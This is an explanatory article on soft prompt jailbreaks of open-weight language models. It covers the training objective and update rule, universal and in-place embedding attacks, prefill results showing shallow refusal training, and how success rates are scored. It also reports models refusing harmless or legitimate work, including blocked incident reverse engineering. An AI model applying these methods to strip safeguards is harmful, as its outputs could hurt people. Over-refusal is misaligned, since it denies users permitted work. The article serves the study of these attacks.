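# Soft prompt attacks on open-weight language models and the security of openly customisable models

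## What is a soft prompt, and what do open weights allow?

A soft prompt is a short series of numerical vectors given to a language model in place of words. A computer creates it through training, starting with arbitrary vectors and adjusting them, often thousands of times, until the model gives the output the trainer wants. The model itself does not change. Researchers developed the method around 2021 as an inexpensive way to adapt one large model to many tasks, such as sorting reviews or answering questions, but the same procedure can produce a soft prompt that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. Training a soft prompt requires access to the model's internal numbers, called weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, keep the weights on their own servers.

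### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. A tokenizer first cuts the text into units called tokens. Common words are usually one token each and rare words break into pieces, so the fragment "The capital of France is" becomes five tokens. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and a table with one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, an embedding has 4,096 numbers, according to the architecture table in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). In this model, the fragment becomes a grid of five rows and 4,096 columns, and the rest of the calculation uses these 20,480 numbers instead of the words.

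The grid passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer recalculates every row and mixes in information from the rows before it, so that the row for "is" comes to carry something about "capital" and "France". Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, write the last step in a form that simplifies to

p(next token) = softmax(W · h)

where h is the final layer's output at the last position and W is a matrix that turns h into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Suppose that only three tokens were in the running, with scores of 5 for "Paris", 2 for "Lyon" and 1 for "the". Their probabilities would be 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

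The embedding table, the matrix W and the matrices inside the layers all consist of weights, numbers that training sets by gradient descent. The trainer runs a text through the model and computes the loss, a number that is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. If that token was "Paris" and the model gave it 10%, the loss is −ln(0.1), about 2.3; at 50% it would be 0.7. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The trainer moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with more text. Soft prompts depend on the fact that the same calculus also gives slopes for the numbers in the input grid.

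Developers train language models in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen mainly for mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The Olmo team trained its model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check.

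Developers usually train a model to refuse during post-training. They include harmful requests in the training examples with a refusal as the right answer, and gradient descent raises the probability of refusing those requests and similar ones. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same billions of weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and geography, not in a separate filter, and it is probabilistic like the rest of the model's behaviour. Training can also make a model refuse too often. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training across many languages, found that attacks on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b almost never worked, but that the model also refused harmless requests at a high rate in every language. The study therefore attributes the low attack success rate to broad refusal.

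### Prompt tuning and prefix tuning

In 2021 the usual way to fit a model to a job was fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights. It worked well, but every job needed its own full copy of the model. Writing a prompt required no extra copies but gave worse results. GPT-3, with a few worked examples in its prompt, scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, while a fine-tuned model one sixteenth its size scored 89.3. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) cites these figures as the reason to look for a method between fine-tuning and prompting.

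Their method, prompt tuning, freezes the whole model. The input text becomes a matrix X with n rows, one for each token. Lester and colleagues put a second matrix P on top of it, with p rows of the same width, and send the combined p + n rows through the layers in the normal way. Training then looks for the P that maximises

Pr(Y | [P; X])

the probability of the correct answer Y given the learned rows followed by the text. The gradient runs back through all the frozen layers to the input, and only P changes. Someone who writes a prompt in words can use only the rows that exist in the embedding table. A row of P can hold any numbers at all, including combinations that match no word in any language.

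A shop might use a language model to sort its customer reviews into "positive" and "negative". It takes reviews that its staff have already labelled and places the same 20 rows of arbitrary numbers in front of each. It measures the probability the model gives to the right label, adjusts the rows to raise that probability, and repeats this until the model labels most of the reviews correctly. It then places the adjusted rows in front of every new review.

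Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on five sizes of T5, a family of Google models. On the smaller models it trailed full fine-tuning. The gap narrowed as the models grew and closed at 11 billion parameters, where prompt tuning had over 20,000 times fewer numbers to learn for each task. Most sizes needed more than one learned vector, but using more than 20 added little, and the largest model did well with a single one. The learned prompts also held up on some unfamiliar material. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, they scored 66.8 on textbook questions, compared with 54.3 for full fine-tuning, although fine-tuning came out slightly ahead on two of the six unfamiliar datasets. The researchers froze each model only after an extra round of ordinary next-word prediction, because T5 had originally been trained to fill gaps in text. Without the extra round, the mid-sized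 models never learned to produce a valid answer on many of the tasks.

Like prompt tuning, prefix tuning, which Li and Liang published in January 2021, leaves the weights unchanged and adds invented positions ahead of the text. It sets the values at those positions in every layer, while prompt tuning sets them only at the input and lets the layers compute the rest. With GPT-2, prefix tuning turned tables of data into sentences about as well as full fine-tuning did, while learning only 0.1% as many numbers. It did less well at summarising news articles with another model, BART, scoring 35.05 against 37.25 for full fine-tuning on a measure of overlap with a reference summary. Setting values in every layer gives the trainer more control but means learning more numbers. Training those numbers directly proved unstable, so Li and Liang generated them from a smaller matrix through a large auxiliary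 network, which they discarded after training.

Neither method became the standard one. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) compared seven parameter-efficient ways of customising Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct on 27 datasets. Prompt tuning had an average score of 50.0. LoRA, which keeps the original weights and learns small matrices to add to them, averaged 80.1 and is what most people now use. The comparison is a little unfair to soft prompts, because the team did limited tuning of settings and suspects that soft prompts need it for each dataset. Even with better settings, though, soft prompts would bring out existing abilities far more readily than they add new ones. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) reports from earlier theoretical work that prompt tuning can succeed only if the new task is not too different from what the model was pretrained on, because the frozen weights must already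 contain the circuits for it.

The method is still used. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) applies it to models that grade other models' answers, to bring their grades closer to those of human raters. Its appeal is partly practical. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) rates soft prompts well because they need little computing and are easy to remove, but marks them down because the user still needs the equipment for training.

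A soft prompt is also tiny. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each come to 81,920 numbers. At 16-bit precision, they take up about 160 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A model that uses vectors of this length has roughly 7 billion weights, or about 85,000 for every number in the soft prompt, and takes up about 14 gigabytes at the same precision. The 100 vectors in Belanec and colleagues' experiment contained 409,600 numbers, which is also 4,096 per vector. One person can train a soft prompt and email it to someone else who has the same model.

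### What each kind of access allows

Learning a soft prompt by gradient descent requires putting arbitrary vectors where the token embeddings normally go and computing gradients back through every layer. Most AI users can do neither, because on a chat site or through a text-only programming interface they send text, which the provider's tokenizer converts, and receive an answer. The provider can also monitor how people use the model. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from CBS News, describes how Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts.

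A fine-tuning service gives customers somewhat more control. They upload examples, and the provider trains a private variant of the model on its own machines. The customer changes the weights without seeing them, and the provider can inspect the examples or close the service. OpenAI opened one for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and thousands of organisations used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI is now winding the service down. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the service have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and existing customers can create no new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Their finished variants will run until OpenAI retires the base models.

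A developer cannot withdraw a downloaded model in this way. Users run it on their own hardware and can read any weight, compute any gradient and edit any part. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such a model is like a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

| Access | What the user can see | What the user can change | What can stop the user |
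|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only service | Answers, and on some services the probabilities of a few tokens | The wording of the input | The provider can screen requests, keep records and close accounts |
| Fine-tuning service | Answers from the customised variant, and summary figures from its training | The model's behaviour, by way of training examples | The provider can reject examples, close accounts or end the service |
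| Downloaded weights | Every weight and every intermediate value | Input vectors, layers and weights | Licence terms, the law and the cost of hardware; the developer has no technical means |

A person's control over an open-weight model depends on how they access it. Many companies run these models for customers as text-only services, and a customer who never downloads the weights has no more control than a user of a closed model. Anyone who wants more control can download the weights.

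### Open weights and open source

"Open source" means more than "downloadable", though people often use it for any model they can download. Open-source software comes with its source code, in the form a programmer would want to modify. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, extends this idea to AI. It requires a developer to release the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, all the training data it can legally share, and a detailed description of any data it can't. When volunteers tested the definition on existing systems, T5, Pythia and an earlier version of Olmo passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, because they lacked required components or because of their licence terms.

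The digital ministers of the G7 (May 2026) proposed a four-step scale of openness. The most open category, "open source AI with open data", includes the full training data. The second, "open source AI", allows exceptions for data that nobody can lawfully or technically share. "Open weights" means weights and the code to run them under a licence without restrictions on use, and "weights available" means the same material under a licence that does restrict use, for example by country or by commercial purpose. The industry analysts at RedMonk applied the scale to 40 models that were not closed and found that half were "open weights" and half "weights available", with none in either open source category.

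The differences between the four steps hardly matter for soft prompts, because a model at any step comes with its weights and the code to run them, and training a soft prompt requires nothing else from the developer. A restrictive licence cannot prevent a use that it forbids. Open data do matter to researchers who want to trace an answer back to the text behind it, which the Olmo release allows.

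### Why people want models they can change

Money is one reason. Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* reports the OECD's estimate that open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed ones at launch, often at a much lower price. That average doesn't show how open models perform on the hardest tasks, where a buyer may need the missing 10%, but they are good value for routine work. Start-ups and researchers gain most because open weights lower the cost of entry, as *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* points out.

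Privacy is another reason to use open weights. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) observes that many businesses and public bodies hold sensitive data that they cannot send to the vendor of a closed model. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep patient records on its own computers. The plan also mentions the worry of depending on a single provider, which customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service have reason to share. Academic researchers need weights for experiments on what happens inside a model, which are impossible through a text interface. These include the experiments that revealed how soft prompts break refusal training.

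People also adapt models to a trade, a language or a house style. Much of this needs no training, and *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods*, a guide from Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, recommends trying an ordinary written prompt first. When a prompt isn't enough, methods that train few numbers save memory and let a user switch quickly between customisations, but they somewhat limit what the model can learn.

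People sometimes have good reasons to get past a model's refusal. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators asked leading closed models to help with reverse engineering, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it looked like an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. AI developers remain divided on the question.

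## How does a learned soft prompt steer a model or break its refusals?

Someone who trains a soft prompt chooses how the model's reply should begin. If the opening is in French, the rest of the reply will normally be in French too. If the opening accepts a request that the model would otherwise refuse, the model often goes on to fulfil it.

### One objective for steering and attack

Let X stand for the embeddings of a request, P for the soft prompt and Y for the desired opening, which consists of m tokens, t₁ to tₘ. The trainer looks for the P that minimises

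L(P) = −ln p(t₁ | X, P) − ln p(t₂ | X, P, t₁) − … − ln p(tₘ | X, P, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

Each p is the probability that the frozen model assigns to one token of the opening, given the request, the soft prompt and the earlier tokens of the opening. L is the cross-entropy loss, which developers also minimise when they train a model's weights. If the model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the tokens of a three-token opening, it would produce the whole opening 36% of the time, and L would be −ln(0.36), about 1.02. Minimising L is equivalent to maximising the probability of the opening, which is the objective Lester and colleagues used for prompt tuning.

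The trainer lowers L by repeating a small adjustment:

new P = old P − α · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which has one slope for each number in the soft prompt P. The sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1, and α is the step size. Every number in P therefore moves by the same amount, in the direction that lowers the loss.

The objective doesn't refer to harm, so the same program can serve different purposes by changing only the target text, Y. A company that wants French replies would use French openings as Y. An attacker would use openings that accept requests the model normally refuses. Pairing those same requests with refusals would train the model to be more cautious.

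The attack dates from 2023. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, observed that researchers had mostly studied attacks made of text, because closed models accept nothing else, and attacked the embeddings of an open-weight model instead. The group developed the idea a year later, when Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, published the adjustment rule above. (The 2023 paper prints it with a plus sign, which would raise the loss.)

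The attacker needs to supply only the opening of the harmful answer. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, give two reasons for leaving the rest open. Many different answers would do, so there is no point in forcing the model towards one, and an answer to one request is useless for the next. However, the loss measures something slightly different from what the attacker wants. Zou and colleagues point out that a prompt can make an agreeable first word more likely just by changing the subject. In the 2023 experiments, some models drifted off topic and repeated the same phrase. The loss is still a fair guide. Schwinn and colleagues found that lower losses went with more toxic replies when they attacked Llama 2, although they did not check whether the replies were correct.

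### A toy example

Imagine a model that answers an English question either in French or in English, and a soft prompt with one vector of only two numbers, x and y. Suppose that the log-odds of a French reply, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of an English one, are

x + 2y − 3

The trainer starts at (0, 0), where the log-odds are −3 and the probability of French is 0.05. Increasing either coordinate would lower the loss. The slope for y is twice as steep, but the update uses only the sign of each slope, so with a step size of 0.5 both coordinates go up by 0.5 at each step.

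| Steps taken | Soft vector | Log-odds | Probability of French | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 4 | (2, 2) | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Now suppose that the trainer has to use a real token, and that the vocabulary has only three, with embeddings at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). They give probabilities of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.12. The trainer can't do better than 0.27, because no token lies near (2, 2). The slopes at (0, 1) don't help much either, because they point towards (0.5, 1.5), where there is no token.

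With only three tokens to try, the trainer can test each one. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, too many to test, and changing a single token can raise or lower the loss by a large amount. The numbers in a soft prompt can change gradually, and the slopes of the loss show which way to move all of them at once.

The example makes gradient descent look easier than it is in a real model. The log-odds here are a linear function of x and y, so the right direction never changes. In a real model it changes after every step, and training can settle on a mediocre soft prompt. The example also understates how well text prompts can work, since most assistants will answer in French if the user asks them to. Text prompts work much less well when developers have trained the model to resist them, as they have with refusals.

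### Searching over words

The best-known attack that uses real tokens is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced. It minimises the same loss but produces a string of text, usually gibberish, that is added after the request. GCG calculates gradients as if tokens could vary continuously and uses them to shortlist replacements for each position. The gradients are unreliable over the distance between one token and another, so GCG runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted replacements, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats the process.

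This extra work helped GCG make Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, produce 88 of 100 specified strings in tests by Zou and colleagues. An older method, AutoPrompt, succeeded with 25, and two other methods for searching over tokens succeeded with none. Schwinn and colleagues needed several orders of magnitude less computing to attack through embeddings. GCG's advantage is that anyone can type its output into a closed model's chat window, and Zou and colleagues found that strings trained on open models sometimes worked there.

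Theory supports the view that searching over words is hard. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that, even for a single question and answer, it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt of real tokens, up to a reasonable length, brings the loss below a given level. No known method for NP-complete problems stays fast on every case as the problem grows. However, the proof relies on specially constructed models that encode logic puzzles, so search may be much easier on ordinary models, as GCG's results suggest. The proof also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find a good soft prompt.

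Vectors can also produce outputs that tokens can't. If a model always picks its likeliest next token, one-token prompts can produce at most as many different texts as there are tokens in its vocabulary. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) argue in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that the continuous space allows more, and they tested this on LLaMA-7B. The model's 32,000 tokens, used one at a time, produced 24,426 different continuations. Varying a single vector produced 46,812 ten-token continuations in a search that was not exhaustive.

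An experiment with coin flips shows the same difference more precisely. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, then looked for prompts that would make them predict one particular coin, with a bias of 0.2. They tried every prompt of six real tokens, where each token is one flip. None was enough, because six flips leave considerable doubt about the coin. If one of the six is heads, for example, the ideal estimate of the chance of heads is 0.25, and further flips can easily shift it. Six soft vectors made the models' predictions as good as they could be, by putting the models into a state that no sequence of six flips could produce. The predictions stayed accurate for much longer sequences than the vectors had been trained on.

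### One request or many, new vectors or altered ones

The objective as written above covers one request. For a universal attack, the trainer takes N requests, each with its own opening, and finds one P that minimises the average loss:

(1/N) · [L₁(P) + L₂(P) + … + L_N(P)]

A trainer who wants a soft prompt that makes a model answer in French needs varied examples. If the only example is a question about the capital of France, with "La capitale de la France est" as the opening, the vectors may encode that phrase and do nothing for a question about cooking. If the trainer uses a hundred questions on different subjects, their openings mainly share the language, so the easiest way to lower the average loss is to make the model speak French. The soft prompt should then work on new questions. Universal attacks rely on the same effect, and those of Schwinn and colleagues worked on many requests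 not used in training.

Prompt tuning puts the vectors in front of the text, while the 2024 attacks put them after the request. The model cannot use vectors placed there while it processes the request, because each row takes in information only from the rows before it. Li and Liang found that for ordinary tasks, learned values placed between the input and the answer did somewhat worse than values placed in front. This may not matter much for an attack, since the vectors still affect every word of the reply.

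Another method adds nothing and changes the embeddings of the request's own tokens. Schwinn and colleagues used it in some of their 2023 experiments. They avoided it in 2024 because they worried that it would fit the target too closely and make the text worse. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, found that this worry was largely unfounded. They add a penalty to the loss:

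L(E) + λ · ‖E − E₀‖²

E₀ holds the original embeddings, E holds the altered ones, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the originals. In all four models tested, the altered vectors stayed so close to the originals that converting each one back to its nearest token gave exactly the original request, and most replies stayed on topic.

The toy example shows how this is possible. The token at (0, 1) gives French a probability of 0.27. Moving to (0.4, 1.4) raises the probability to 0.55, and (0, 1) is still the nearest token. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, so tiny changes add up. If the log-odds had a slope of 1 for each of 4,096 numbers, increasing each number by 0.001 would raise the log-odds by about 4, more than enough to take a probability from 0.2 to 0.9. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which tests defences, reports that successful vectors of this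 kind had almost the same length and direction as the originals, even with no penalty for moving away. Limiting the distance was therefore not a useful way to weaken the attack for testing, so the researchers instead let the attacker change only some of the numbers in each vector.

### Why the opening matters so much

The attack depends on the model continuing to comply once it has started. Schwinn and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model is likely to stay in this "mode". Zou and colleagues had already reported this, crediting studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. None of these papers explained why refusal training is so easy to undo at the start of a reply.

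The best evidence comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which tested base models, which have had no refusal training, on 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the harmful share fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models could already continue a refusal, so refusal training could achieve most of its effect just by teaching them to start one.

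Qi and colleagues found signs that training does take this shortcut. They compared the probabilities that base models and the finished assistants gave to each token of the same harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the assistants' rate of harmful output rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part got longer. This is probably because training includes few harmful beginnings to correct. People who write example refusals don't start with half of a harmful answer, and in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful beginning.

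Newer models behave similarly. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, supplied the start of the reply to 50 open-weight models from six providers and got harmful answers from all of them. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. Some models that reason before they answer were more resistant. Qwen3-Next Thinking answered 75% of the requests, compared with nearly 100% for most others, where a request counted as answered if any of 115 attempts succeeded. These experiments supplied the start of the reply as ordinary text. A soft prompt instead makes the model write the start itself, and the model then continues from it in the same way.

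Researchers disagree about why training concentrates on the opening. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, think it is because the rest of a refusal is too predictable for the model to learn anything from it. The slope of the loss with respect to the right token's score is p − 1, where p is the token's probability. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.05, the slope is −0.95 and training changes the weights a lot. At 0.95, the slope is −0.05 and the weights barely change. Lyu and colleagues prove that learning nearly stops after the first few tokens if the base model gives the rest of the reply probabilities near 1. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply at first but levelled off nearer 0.5, which would slow learning later in the reply but not stop it.

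*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow refusal training to the way all language models are trained. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive corrections from many parts of the loss, while corrections for later tokens pass through longer chains of calculation and weaken on the way. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that this does not make shallow refusal training inevitable. It compares standard training with training in stages by measuring how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer becomes. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, standard training lowered the log-probability by 3.3 on average, which makes a token about 27 times less likely. Training in stages lowered it by 9.0, which makes a token about 8,000 times less likely. Even standard training had some effect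 well into the reply, but not enough to stop a model that had already begun to comply.

Making the training deeper may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues let a model get well into a refusal, inserted a short harmful passage, and found that the model could switch to the harmful answer and continue it. They conclude that a model needs to learn to recover at any point, not just to refuse for longer. The model's internal values seem to contain the information it would need to recover, even while it is writing a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies and examined the internal values at that point. A simple classifier could tell from them that the reply was harmful, and could do so more easily the longer the reply had run.

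Another advantage of a soft prompt over a supplied opening is that the soft prompt stays in the input while the model writes, so it can affect every token, not just the first few.

### What a soft prompt cannot make a model do

A soft prompt can only work with what the frozen weights do to it. Petrov and colleagues worked out the consequences for attention, the part of each layer that mixes information between positions. Attention gives every position a weight, and the weights add up to one. Suppose that a model gives three words weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and that a soft vector placed in front of them takes half of the total. The words now get 30%, 15% and 5%. The soft vector has reduced all three, but the first word still gets twice as much as the second. The output of the layer becomes

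a · v + (1 − a) · (old output)

where a is the share of attention that goes to the soft vector, and v is a fixed vector that does not depend on the words. So a single soft vector can push the layer's output in one direction, but it can't make the layer look at different words. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that decide where attention goes.

Petrov and colleagues tested this with small models that sort numbers, using prefix tuning, which is at least as powerful as a soft prompt. When a model trained to sort in ascending order had to learn descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy and prefix tuning 0%. Another model had learned four tasks, sorting in either order and adding one or two to each number, with nothing in the input to show which was wanted. It got each task right about a quarter of the time. A learned prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between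 90% and 98%. With a prefix, a larger model could combine two tasks it knew, sorting the numbers and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy, but it reached only 1% on a new task that required counting repeated numbers.

The prefix's length probably did not cause its failure at counting. In a separate test, LoRA, which adds small matrices to the weights, learned the counting task to 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%. Genewein and colleagues found a similar limit with coins. Their soft prompts worked perfectly for one coin but not for a mixture of two, where each sequence came from a coin with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8. The models had learned to narrow their estimate to a single value, and no soft prompt got them to keep two possibilities open properly. Changing the weights helped, but increasing the number of vectors from 6 to 25 made no real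 difference.

Other theorists have proved results that seem to contradict this. According to the review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a frozen model with suitable weights and the right prefix can imitate any continuous function from one sequence to another. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showed that even a single attention layer with random weights can approximate a wide range of numerical functions, given a suitable soft prompt.

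The way these prompts work mostly resolves the contradiction. In Hsu and Lai's construction, each soft vector stores one example of the function's value, and the layer averages the examples closest to the question. The prompt holds the knowledge, so it gets long. For the smoothest functions they cover, halving the error takes about three times as many vectors if the function depends on one variable and about 64 times as many if it depends on ten. Petrov and colleagues likewise found that a soft vector could control everything a model does if the model was built to use the vector as a lookup table, but they doubt that ordinary training produces such models. A soft prompt of 20 vectors has little room for a lookup table, so it has to rely on abilities already in the weights.

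Petrov and colleagues infer from the success of adversarial prompts that refusal training hides unwanted abilities without removing them. Universal soft prompts strengthen that inference. If a soft prompt gets a model to answer requests that weren't used to train the prompt, the prompt can't have stored the answers, so they must come from the model.

The theory is less settled. Petrov and colleagues called soft prompts "strictly" less expressive than full fine-tuning in the first version of their paper, but changed this to "potentially" in the final version. Their experiments used toy models, and in a model with many layers, changing one layer's output can alter attention in the next. Their proof covers vectors placed before the request, while the 2024 attacks placed them after it. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether vectors in that position can do more.

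## How well do soft prompt attacks work, and are they easier than the alternatives?

Soft prompt attacks often stop a model from refusing, but published success rates range from 17% to 100%. Much of the difference comes from how researchers judge success and how many tries they allow. In the broadest comparison so far, fine-tuning did more damage than a soft prompt attack. A fine-tuned model is also easier to use and share.

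### The 2024 results

Schwinn and colleagues published their main results in February 2024. They attacked four open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Llama Guard, which Meta made to screen conversations for harmful content. Their 520 requests came from AdvBench, a list that Zou and colleagues had compiled to test GCG. A program counted an attack as a success if the reply contained none of a set of phrases that usually signal a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "I can't assist".

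In the individual attacks, the team trained a new soft prompt for each request and collected several replies during training. An attack counted as successful if any of these replies passed the keyword test. By this measure, the attacks succeeded for every request on every model, except that single-vector soft prompts scored 99.4% on Vicuna. A stricter measure used only the reply collected when the model first gave the desired opening. Under this measure, the success rate fell as low as 68.5%, and Llama 2 was the most resistant model.

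The team also trained universal soft prompts on a quarter of the requests and tested them on the other 390. On Llama 2, one of these prompts succeeded on 93.6% of the unseen requests, compared with 88.8% for a copy of the model that the team had fine-tuned to remove its refusals. The soft prompt also needed less memory and fewer training steps, so the team presented it as both more effective and less computationally demanding than fine-tuning. Universal soft prompts from the end of training did worse than those from earlier on, which is one reason why collecting replies at several points in training raised the scores.

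For the final version, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Schwinn and colleagues replaced AdvBench with requests from HarmBench, a newer benchmark. They also replaced the keyword test with a judge, a language model that decides whether each reply is harmful. Each individual attack had 20 chances to succeed, and the success rate was still 100% on every model, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The universal attack's success rate on Llama 2 fell slightly, to 91.6%.

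The figure for fine-tuning is 88.8% in both versions, although the requests and the scoring changed between them. This could be a coincidence, or the final paper could have kept the old number. Either way, a lead of three to five percentage points over one short fine-tuning run is weak evidence that soft prompts are stronger. Fine-tuning was only a comparison, so the team had little reason to look for the best possible fine-tuning attack.

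The evidence on speed is better, at least against text attacks. Each soft prompt took an average of 1.1 to 1.4 seconds of computing, depending on the model, while four text attacks, including GCG, took between 213 and 2,216 seconds. One of the four also reached 100% success on the three models where the team could run it, but it needs a person to write a suitable template for each model.

### How researchers count successes

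A keyword test is easy to run and repeat, but it measures only whether the model avoided certain phrases. Li and colleagues showed how misleading this can be when they ran the 2024 soft prompt attack on four models and scored the replies with both a keyword test and two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Under the second method, they counted a reply as harmful only if both judges agreed that it was. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests on which the soft prompt succeeded, and the same figure for the team's own attack, which alters the request's embeddings in place.

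| Model | Soft prompt, keywords | Soft prompt, two judges | In-place attack, keywords | In-place attack, two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 69.8 | 46.2 | 70.6 | 78.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6 | 49.2 | 59.6 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 18.9 | 18.3 | 38.7 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.7 | 18.1 | 88.3 | 75.6 |

The soft prompt attack on Llama 3.2 appeared to succeed on four out of five requests under the keyword test, but on fewer than one in five according to the judges. Llama 3.2 also seems the easiest of the four models to attack this way under the keyword test, while the judges' scores put it level with Qwen3 as the hardest.

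The replies that wrongly passed the keyword test were often useless. In one, a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then listed flour, water, salt and baking powder. Another reply repeated the same two letters until it reached the length limit. One model refused in Chinese, which a list of English phrases can't detect, and another answered a request for malicious software with the opening of a screenplay about students at their computers. These examples came from several kinds of attack, but soft prompts had the highest rate of such errors. Across the study's two benchmarks, 32.7% of replies to soft prompt attacks passed the keyword test although both judges rated them safe.

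Keyword tests also count some harmful replies as refusals. The list of phrases includes words such as "illegal" and "dangerous", so a reply that gives harmful instructions with a warning can fail the test. This is why the judges' scores for the in-place attack on Qwen3 are almost twice the keyword score. Among replies to soft prompts, 14.6% were harmful according to both judges but failed the keyword test. On Qwen3, the keyword score for soft prompts almost matches the judges' score, but this may only be because the two kinds of error cancelled out.

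AI judges make mistakes as well. *TamperBench*, a study of many attacks, described below, scored its results with two versions of the same judge. After deliberate attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct, one version gave the replies an average harmfulness of 0.85 out of 1 and the other 0.76. Li and colleagues' two judges agreed on 88% of replies and ranked the attacks in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

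*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study from a group that includes Leo Schwinn, compared four AI judges with human ratings of 6,642 replies. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better on average than chance. Judges aren't necessarily wrong about half of all replies, because the researchers sent human raters only replies that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. But the remaining replies are the ones that determine an attack's success rate. None of the attacks in the study used soft prompts, so its results can't be used to correct the figures in the table, but they are a reason to distrust any score from a single judge.

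### Why the number of tries matters

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. If each try has a probability q of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

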